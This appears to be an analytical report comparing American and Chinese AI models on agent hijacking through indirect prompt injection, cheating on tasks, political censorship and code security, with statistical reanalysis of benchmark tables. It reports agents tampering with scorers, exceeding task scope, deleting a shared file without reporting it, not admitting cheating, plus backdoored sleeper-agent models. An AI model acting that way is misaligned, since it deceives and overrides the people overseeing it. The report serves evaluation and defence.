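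An evaluator with such interests can slant its findings without falsifying anything, by choosing which models to test, whether to leave the filters on and which result to put in the headline. It also decides what counts as a failure, and the US and Chinese governments disagree about that most when the subject is politics. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who notes that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. CAISI would mark a model down for repeating the Chinese Communist Party's position on Taiwan, which a Chinese regulator could well reward.

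Evaluators in the United States and China have roughly the same aims on weapons and cyberattacks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tests for cyber offence and for biological and chemical risks, as CAISI does. The laboratory also tests for dangers such as self-replication and collusion between AI systems, and sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks it considers unacceptable.

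The best evidence against a strong national bias comes from evaluators whose results favour another country's models. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, reports in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* that the American GPT and Claude families have had consistently low risk scores in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes in risk that later declined. CAISI, a US government body, reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried.

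American evaluators also criticise American products. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each produced a feasible plan for an attack in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). This is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that Claude and GPT withstood its tests, because GAO needed only one success per product, while FAR.AI was looking for a jailbreak that works on most requests. GAO didn't test any Chinese products, so its results can't show whether they would have done worse.

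Evaluators in different countries may reach the same conclusion because they share a flawed method. If they all test Chinese models without filters and American models with them, they will all find a gap. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments. CAISI could make much of the missing comparison by putting its existing questions to Z.ai's own service and to American open-weight models running on CAISI's servers.

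## Tests of agent hijacking, and how much the country label explains

How often a model refuses harmful requests doesn't determine how easily an attacker can hijack an agent built on it, so researchers test hijacking separately. Two of these tests cover both American and Chinese models, and the larger one includes enough models to calculate how much of the variation in results the country label explains.

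### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary job, such as checking email or fixing a bug, and the attacker controlled one piece of the material the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded.

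That second condition is realistic, because nobody will investigate if the accountants' agent forwards a client's tax return and then reports that the email is sorted. But it also means the published rates understate how often agents did what the attacker wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining conditions in roughly half of those.

Attackers succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. Both models are American. The Chinese model Kimi K2 was in between, at 4.8%. The comparison between Gemini and Kimi isn't quite fair, because Gemini was also tested on operating a computer by looking at the screen, which Kimi can't do, and attackers succeeded especially often against Gemini in those scenarios. Without them, Gemini's rate would still have been the highest, but by a smaller margin.

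The organisers hid the models' names so participants couldn't target a company they disliked. They also asked providers to switch off their filters. The competition therefore avoids the main weakness of CAISI's comparisons, in which only the American models had filters. However, the results describe the models themselves, and the products people buy may be better protected.

Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models ranked first. Staff from OpenAI and Meta also co-wrote the paper. The models' names were hidden, which makes favouritism difficult, and most models faced a similar number of attackers. But the 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity, so the ranking partly reflects what a small group of skilled people chose to try.

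Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31. Squaring that figure shows that the scores explained about 10% of the variation in attack success, and with only 13 models, the correlation could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes that robustness didn't rise uniformly with capability.

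After the competition, the organisers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The attacks worked most often on a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL (53%), and an American one, Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, describes the problem as a structural weakness in how language models process instructions. If that is right, developers in every country face it, though some have reduced it much more than others.

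### Why rates differ between tests

The 0.5% rate depends on the attacks used and, as with jailbreaks, the risk grows with repeated attempts. The Decoder reports results from another Gray Swan benchmark, with stronger attacks, in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would grow to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The real figures are lower, presumably because some targets resist repeated attempts. Even so, in a test like this one, an attacker who can send the accountants 100 emails is more likely than not to succeed.

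Other tests give much higher rates. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Simon Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios, and every model failed most of them. Results for the same model can also vary widely between tests. GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack that CAISI tried, but attacks succeeded against it 39% of the time in a test by the security company PromptArmor.

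The developers' own figures don't help buyers much in judging which product is safer. VentureBeat contrasts a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks in one setting with a 31.5% success rate for an attacker who adapted in real time across 129 browser environments. Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to hijacking but gave no number.

For these reasons, one should compare models only within a single test, and preferably one that covers many developers.

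### Twenty-two models in one test

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* meets that requirement. Its table covered 14 American and eight Chinese models in November 2026. The company gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and plants attacks modelled on ones its researchers have found in real products. It counts an attack as successful if it has a serious result, such as stolen data or installed ransomware.

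PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits if agents look vulnerable, and it advertises how often its attacks succeed. This is a reason to doubt how high the attack success rates are overall, but less reason to doubt the models' ranking, since the company has no obvious interest in making Google look better than xAI.

| Developer | Country | Attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon 2.4%, Gemini 4 Argon 4.3%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 22.4% |
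| OpenAI | US | GPT-6 Astra 7.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 33.3% |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 10.0%, Claude Opus 5 10.0% |
| Meta | US | Muse Wonder 15.2%, Muse Spark 1.1 38.6% |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling 2 Small 30.0%, Inkling 39.0% |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.7 33.3%, Grok 4.5 91.4% |
| Reflection | US | Beam 72.9% |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-Max 30.5%, Qwen3.7-Max 36.2% |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 31.4%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 50.0% |
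| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 37.1%, GLM-5.2 39.0% |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Flash 49.5%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51.4% |

PromptArmor gives margins of error of about two to seven percentage points, which may be too narrow. All 22 rates are consistent with 210 runs per model, which would be 42 test cases run five times each. Five runs of the same case are likely to turn out alike, so they contain less information than five different cases would. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little.

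### How much the country explains

Attacks succeeded against the American models 29.3% of the time on average and against the Chinese ones 40.6% of the time. The average for all 22 is 33.4%. The American average is 4.12 points below that and the Chinese average 7.21 points above it, so the between-group sum of squares is:

14 × 4.12² + 8 × 7.21² ≈ 653

The total sum of squares is about 9,939. Country therefore explains 653 ÷ 9,939, or about 7% of the variance.

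Grouping the models by their 11 developers explains 72% of the variance. Part of that is automatic, because each developer has one home country, so grouping by developer can never explain less than grouping by country. Small groups also fit their own averages closely, and a group of one, like Reflection's, fits perfectly. Sorting the 22 models at random into 11 groups would still explain 10 ÷ 21, or 48%, of the variance on average, compared with about 5% for two random groups.

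The usual correction for this is:

adjusted variance explained = 1 − (1 − variance explained) × (n − 1) ÷ (n − g)

where n is the number of models and g the number of groups. For country, this is 1 − 0.934 × 21 ÷ 20, and for developer, 1 − 0.279 × 21 ÷ 11.

| Label | Groups | Variance explained | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 2 | 7% | 2% |
| Developer | 11 | 72% | 47% |

The developer seems to matter far more than the country, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. By a standard F test, about 5% of meaningless groupings would explain the results as well as grouping by developer does.

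A simpler comparison gives a similar result. Two models picked at random from the table differ by 24 points on average, as do two models from the same country. Two from the same developer differ by 15. So knowing how one American model performed doesn't help the accountants predict how another will perform, though it helps somewhat if both come from the same company.

### Why the American model usually wins anyway

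Even so, a buyer who always chose the American model over a Chinese one would have gotten the more robust model about 75% of the time. There are 14 × 8 = 112 ways to pair an American model with a Chinese one. The American model is more robust in 83 of these pairs and less robust in 28, and one pair is tied. The 75% figure counts the tie as half.

The two results are compatible because American models are both the most and the least robust in the table. The eight most robust models are all American and win all 64 of their pairs. The two least robust, Grok 4.5 and Beam, are also American and lose all 16 of theirs. The other four American models rank among the Chinese ones and win 19 pairs, lose 12 and tie one.

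Grok 4.5 and Beam account for only 16 of the pairs the American side loses, but they have a large effect on the variance. They raise the American average from 20.5% to 29.3%, which makes the gap between the countries look much smaller, and they add a lot of variation that country can't explain. Country would explain 20% of the variance without Grok 4.5 and 43% without both models. With both removed, the American model would win 87% of pairs.

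There is no good reason to leave them out, since people could buy or download both. But if one model can change the result from 20% to 7%, the 7% isn't a stable fact about American and Chinese AI. PromptArmor chose which models to test, and they are not a random sample of what either country produces, so the figures describe only these models in this test.

In this table, knowing that a model is Chinese also helps a buyer predict its result more than knowing that it is American. The Chinese models all do rather poorly, scoring between 30.5% and 51.4%, and pairs of them differ by 10 points on average. The American models range from 2.4% to 91.4%, and pairs differ by 28 points on average.

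The 75% also rests on less evidence than it would if the 112 pairs were independent, because models from one developer tend to resemble each other and the comparison includes only seven American and four Chinese developers. When each developer is represented by its best model, the American model wins 22 of 28 pairs, or 79%. If the country label were unrelated to the results, a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance about 16% of the time.

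If the accountants knew only the countries of two models, the American one would be the better choice. When that choice is wrong, the American model does worse by 25 points on average, mostly because of Grok 4.5 and Beam. But the accountants would rarely know only the country, because when a product names its model, they can look up that model's own result.

### Open and closed weights

Most of the Chinese models that Western companies use are open-weight, so the country label may be a proxy for openness. Twelve of the 22 models are easy to classify as open or closed. The seven from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, while Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Beam are open. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces Beam as Reflection's first open-weight model.

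On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time against the closed models in this group and 48.9% of the time against the open ones. The closed model was more robust in 34 of 35 pairs, the exception being GPT-5.6 Sol, which did slightly worse than Kimi K3. Among these 12 models, openness explains 69% of the variance and country explains 25%.

The apparent evidence that openness explains the scores much better than nationality depends on one model, Beam. All seven closed models are American and four of the five open ones are Chinese, so without Beam we couldn't separate the effects of openness and nationality. Beam is an open American model that scored worse than any Chinese one, as we'd expect if openness mattered and nationality didn't. But it is also the first model from a new developer, and inexperience could explain its score just as well.

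The remaining ten models are harder to classify as open or closed. If each developer's models in the table are either all open or all closed, then GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are open, and only the models from xAI, Meta, Thinking Machines and Alibaba are uncertain. Across the 16 possible combinations, openness explains between 13% and 47% of the variance among all 22 models. Nearly all of that range depends on how Grok 4.5 is classified. If xAI's models are closed, as Grok 4.1 Fast was in Cisco's study of closed models, the range narrows to 13–20%.

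Openness and country each divide the models into two groups, so their figures can be compared without adjustment. Openness explains about two or three times as much as country does, but far less than the developer does.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't in itself change how the model reacts to a planted instruction, but it lets attackers practise on their own copy without limit. Smaller safety budgets or missing filters could also explain the gap. Filters probably aren't the whole explanation, because Dziemian and colleagues found that Claude and GPT models were still more robust than the open-weight ones in the competition, where the organisers had switched filters off.

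Beam's results also show that a model's refusals are a poor guide to how well it resists hijacking. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and came second of 13 models at refusing dangerous questions about biology. Yet nearly three-quarters of PromptArmor's attacks on it succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol is a milder case, as one of two models that held up in the tests reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but a third of the hijacking attacks on it worked. Grok 4.5 did badly in both sets of tests. A provider that advertises how reliably its model refuses could therefore easily mislead the accountants.

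### From one version to the next

In seven cases in the table, a newer model can be treated as the successor of an older one. These cases bear on whether a buyer should expect a developer's next model to be easy to hijack if its earlier models were.

| Older model | Newer model | Attack success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.7 | 91.4% → 33.3% | −58.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 33.3% → 7.6% | −25.7 |
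| Inkling | Inkling 2 Small | 39.0% → 30.0% | −9.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 36.2% → 30.5% | −5.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.3% → 2.4% | −1.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | 39.0% → 37.1% | −1.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 31.4% → 50.0% | +18.6 |

Six of the seven newer models did better than their predecessors, although the smaller improvements could be chance. xAI's improvement was too large to be chance. Grok 4.5 was by far the most vulnerable model in the table, while Grok 4.7 was average. A buyer who ruled out Grok 4.7 because of Grok 4.5 would have relied on a result that no longer applied, and one who upgraded from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro would have got an agent that was easier to hijack.

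Not all of these are like-for-like replacements. Inkling 2 Small and Kimi K3.1 Pro have names that suggest a different size or tier from their predecessors. Gray Swan lists GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra as separate models released on the same day, so OpenAI evidently sells Sol and Astra side by side. Part of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra may therefore come from comparing two different products. Training may also explain part of it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described an automated attacker that the company had built to find weaknesses in its models so that it could fix them before wider release.

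Google's results changed even more over a longer period. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the competition, and its Gemini 4 Carbon is the most robust in PromptArmor's table. Those two tests used different attacks, but the competition's organisers also re-ran the same 2,679 successful attacks against each model. Of these, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

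That comparison is somewhat biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because participants had developed 344 of the attacks against it and none against Gemini 3 Pro. But the bias is too small to explain the difference. Even if all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 37% of the other attacks must also have worked on it, compared with at most about 18% on Gemini 3 Pro.

Weaknesses can also remain after an update. Struppek and colleagues found that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked without changes on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This concerns misuse, not hijacking, but it is a more useful track record than an old score because it shows whether a developer fixes publicly known problems. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that Chinese open-weight models' resistance to attack varied a lot by model, version and month.

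The seven cases also allow a rough test of how well the old scores predict the new ones. A buyer who chose between two of the newer models by picking the one whose predecessor did better would do only slightly better than chance. Of the 21 possible pairs, the buyer would be right in 13 and wrong in seven, and the predecessors were tied in the remaining one.

The country label does surprisingly well in the twelve of the 21 choices that are between an American and a Chinese model. The buyer would be right in eleven of them going by country, compared with six going by the predecessors, which would also give five wrong choices and one tie. One of the eleven depends on Inkling 2 Small's half-point lead over Qwen3.8-Max. Beam isn't among the seven models because it has no predecessor. With so few models, I wouldn't conclude that nationality predicts better than track record in general. But the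 result does count against replacing "avoid Chinese models" with "avoid developers whose last model did badly" and expecting a large improvement.

A test of the exact version avoids both problems if the buyer knows which version they are getting. If a host switches the accountants from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, a test of K3 no longer covers the agent that reads their email.

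## Tests of conduct: cheating, censorship and code quality

Even when nobody is attacking it, an AI system may cheat by taking a shortcut and reporting the task as done, give a politically slanted answer, or write code that a criminal can exploit. Only political slant clearly varies with the developer's country. Cheating varies more with the developer and the model version, and there is too little evidence on code security to rank countries.

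### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Developers train agents partly by rewarding them when an automatic check indicates that they finished a task. If a shortcut passes the check, the agent can learn the shortcut instead of the task. Researchers call this cheating or reward hacking.

Gray Swan's tracker includes a cheating test of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The accountants could see the same fault in an agent that balances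 a ledger by adding an entry nobody can explain.

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
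| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and others | Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |

The last row combines Faisal's range with InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. Small differences in the table mean little because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

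At least nine American models cheated less than the models from Z.ai and Moonshot, and at least two cheated more, wherever the Z.ai and Moonshot models fall within the open-weight range. A buyer who chose by country would usually have chosen well, as with hijacking, but could also have picked the worst model in the table.

The nine models with exact scores are all American, so country explains none of the differences among them. Grouping them by developer explains 58% of the variance, compared with 38% on average for random groups of the same sizes. That is weak evidence that the developer matters. Nearly all of the remaining variance comes from Google's models, whose scores range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A firm that switches to Google's cheaper Flash line to save money may get an agent that needs much more checking.

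A good score on cheating doesn't imply a good score on hijacking. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, also covers Gray Swan's hijacking test, in which each model faced 15 attacks. Attackers hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon least often, 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, although Google's models did worse than OpenAI's on cheating. They hijacked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Like Reflection's Beam, Nemotron is an American open-weight model that was easier to hijack than Chinese ones. This makes it a little more likely that open release, or something that tends to go with it, matters more than nationality.

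### Cheating on hacking tasks

For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. The rules limited what the models could attack, and AISI counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports cheating rates for five models, each tested over 475 runs: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Both Anthropic models cheated less than all three OpenAI models, whereas OpenAI's newest models did best in Gray Swan's test. AISI tested no Chinese models, so its results can't show whether a provider's country matters.

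AISI's 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gray Swan's 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra are not comparable, so they are not evidence that OpenAI had nearly eliminated cheating. AISI's agents were already attacking one system, so attacking a forbidden one was only a small step, while Gray Swan's agents were doing ordinary work. The two organisations also define cheating differently. AISI counted attempts, and the AI model it used to find them may have missed some.

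Even within one test, the cheating rate depends on what the user tells the agent. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with no warning against cheating and in 8.5% with the strictest warning. Even then, eight models passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when warned, but this may be chance, because each model had only 23 runs per set of instructions, so a single run changes its rate by more than four percentage points.

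Kouremetis also shows that cheating can inflate a model's scores. With no warning, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A buyer who compares published scores on such tasks may therefore favor a model because it cheats more successfully.

Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is an unreliable check. The models AISI tested didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into AISI's systems.

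AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks the details of training largely determine how often a model cheats. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, reaches a similar view from programming tasks. Gui removed every way for the correct answer to leak, yet nearly every model still searched for it, first in the project's history and then across the whole file system. The models searched mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks they learned to do this in training exercises where the answer could be found.

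If flawed training exercises teach models to cheat, any developer can make this mistake and correct it by fixing the exercises. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and at least one Claude model never took them. Training agents therefore doesn't inevitably make them cheat, but a buyer has to look up the results for the exact model version.

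### How Chinese rules shape a model's answers

Political censorship differs from cheating because the law requires it of developers in one country but not the other. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces Chinese requirements to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and rules on online content from 2020, which oblige companies to filter content and penalise those that don't. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values".

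In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical standard that sets numerical thresholds for this. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of a second set it ought to answer. The second threshold prevents a developer from complying by making the model refuse everything about China. Under the standard, developers should also not use a source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful under Chinese rules.

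A developer can censor a model by choosing what text it learns from, by training it later to refuse or deflect, or by adding a filter to the service. A downloaded copy of the model keeps the effects of the first two methods but doesn't include the filter.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found signs that both a filter and training suppress information in DeepSeek-R1's answers. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked the model in Mandarin, through DeepSeek's own service, to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics. Sometimes the service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter. In other cases the model answered but left out facts it had mentioned in its written reasoning. A filter that only blocks answers can't explain these omissions, so the model probably learned to make them in training.

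### What remains after a download

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from R1, which are smaller models trained on its answers. Users of these models may therefore encounter Chinese censorship in a product that doesn't carry a Chinese company's name.

Researchers can partly locate the behaviour inside a downloaded model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature (roughly, a pattern of activity) that corresponds to agreement with the Chinese government's positions in both a DeepSeek-R1 model and Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers measured its effect on answers to 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Tibet and press freedom.

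Further training can remove much of the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched a smaller version of R1 1776 for topics it would refuse. The uncompressed model still answered questions about the censored subjects, but refusals in line with the Chinese government's views reappeared after the researchers compressed it, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware. The retraining had evidently suppressed the old behaviour without fully erasing it, so a host that runs a compressed version should test that version.

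### Chinese and English

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models with requests that were identical except for their political details. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when a request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. Each model was compared with itself, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain the gap. The gap appeared even among open-weight models.

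Whether a request could bring people together to act mattered most. Chinese models often refused to help mobilise people, even for peaceful activity that supported the government. In Chinese, they shifted from refusing to deflecting, which means replying without giving what the user asked for. A deflection is harder to notice than a refusal, especially for someone who doesn't already know the answer.

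Two other studies also found that models' answers change with the language of the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) had models rate how acceptable people's conduct was in various scenarios. DeepSeek differed most from Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok on Mandarin scenarios involving institutions, such as those about corruption. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, and because it included only one Chinese model, the difference could be peculiar to DeepSeek.

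*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) looked at how models recognise and handle sensitive subjects. Switching to Chinese changed the models' answers but not whether they recognised the subject, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. Human reviewers read 128 Chinese answers from four models, each given the same 32 prompts, and found four distinct strategies. Counting refusals would miss most of that variety.

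In the same study, a first check with a sample of eight misleadingly suggested that many models, including some from outside China, treated subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party differently. The fuller results showed that this was concentrated in Chinese models used through an online service. Chinese models also refused plain factual questions, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as the requests became more extreme. This difference helps distinguish political censorship from ordinary caution.

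A company that tests a Chinese model only in English may therefore underestimate the censorship its Chinese-speaking customers will meet.

### When censorship looks like safety

Censorship can also distort safety scores by making models look safer. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether 19 models will help with information operations, meaning campaigns to spread political claims. Models from the two Chinese labs in the test complied less than most Western ones. The researchers also gave the models true claims that are critical of China, and concluded that censorship explains part of the Chinese models' low compliance.

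Ten of the 19 models complied with requests involving claims critical of China less than ten percentage points less often than with those involving harmless political claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China (83%) than when they were harmless (70%). That suggests no special caution about China, but the model still refused 30% of the harmless political requests.

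### The slant of American models

American models have political leanings too. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. They saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. People perceived less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

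An accurate answer can look biased to someone who dislikes it, so perceived slant isn't the same as error. The study also used models that are now old. But the large gap between OpenAI and Google shows that a buyer can't predict much about how strongly a model will seem to lean from the fact that it is American.

American models may also share assumptions that American users don't notice. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* found a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1, alongside the features in the Chinese models. Most tests of censorship use subjects that the Chinese government is known to suppress, such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan, so they can't reveal what American models leave out. CAISI's score for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives has the same limitation.

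The US government has also put some pressure on developers. A July 2025 executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order applies to government purchases, whereas the Chinese rules cover services offered to the public.

### Whether origin predicts best here

National origin seems to predict censorship of Chinese politics better than it predicts hijacking or cheating. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. PromptArmor's hijacking results showed no comparable split by origin, since American models were both the best and the worst.

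Censorship also has a known cause, since Chinese developers all face the same legal requirements. A buyer can therefore expect some censorship in a new Chinese model before anyone has tested it. No comparable law makes Chinese agents easier to hijack or more likely to cheat.

However, a model's country of origin predicts censorship only on certain subjects. It works best for questions in Chinese and less well once someone retrains the model. It also doesn't show how a particular model will censor, since *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* describes four strategies. A newspaper or a school with Chinese-speaking pupils should give weight to the country of origin. The accountants could reasonably ignore it when they summarise tax files, but not when they ask the model to assess political risk for a client with a factory in Xinjiang.

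### Code that gets worse near sensitive subjects

Censorship would matter to many more buyers if it affected the quality of unrelated work. CrowdStrike (2025), an American security company, reported evidence of this in *CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software*. Its researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 from downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's own filters could not affect the results. They combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in context, some mentioning subjects sensitive in China, and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts.

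When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% of R1's programs had security flaws, compared with 19% without any such mention. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is correct in relative terms, but the absolute increase is about eight programs in every hundred.

The evidence for that increase is weaker than the number of prompts suggests. Each variation had only 250 runs, and the 27.2% result is the largest increase CrowdStrike highlighted. If none of the variations had any effect, the highest of about 120 results would still reach 27.2% roughly one time in ten.

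Other results in the study are harder to attribute to chance. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often planned the whole program in its reasoning before refusing. The researchers ran the weights themselves, so the refusals must come from training. When they asked for a Uyghur community centre website, 35% of the versions stored passwords insecurely, while a similar website for a football fan club had less severe flaws.

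CrowdStrike doesn't think DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line may have had a side effect, making its work worse in general when a prompt contains words such as "Uyghur". Training has had similar side effects before. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. This makes CrowdStrike's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. R1 may also have learned from poorer examples of code that mention these places and groups.

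DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and no other team appears to have replicated the study on a current model. A replication should include topics that are sensitive in the United States, to check whether American models have the same weakness.

### Insecure code from every country

For most buyers, the ordinary rate of flaws matters more than what happens when a prompt mentions Tibet. Veracode, another security company, tested more than 100 models for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* and found known types of flaws in 45% of the code samples. That rate can't be compared with R1's 19% because the tasks were different.

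In *BaxBench*, Vero and colleagues (2025) had American and Chinese models write the server side of the same web applications. On average, they were able to break into about half of each model's working programs. That rate is high for American and Chinese models alike, so it gives no reason to trust code because it comes from an American model. The models in both studies are now old, and the rates may have changed a lot.

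### Deliberate backdoors

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic and other organisations, trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A developer could therefore hide a backdoor in a downloadable model, and a buyer who didn't know the trigger would have little chance of finding it.

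Nobody appears to have publicly shown that a commercial developer, Chinese or American, has done this. CrowdStrike's results look more like a side effect than sabotage. Someone who wanted to break into Tibetan control systems would probably want more than a few extra flaws per hundred programs, and would avoid having the model refuse to write code for Falun Gong, because refusals attract attention.

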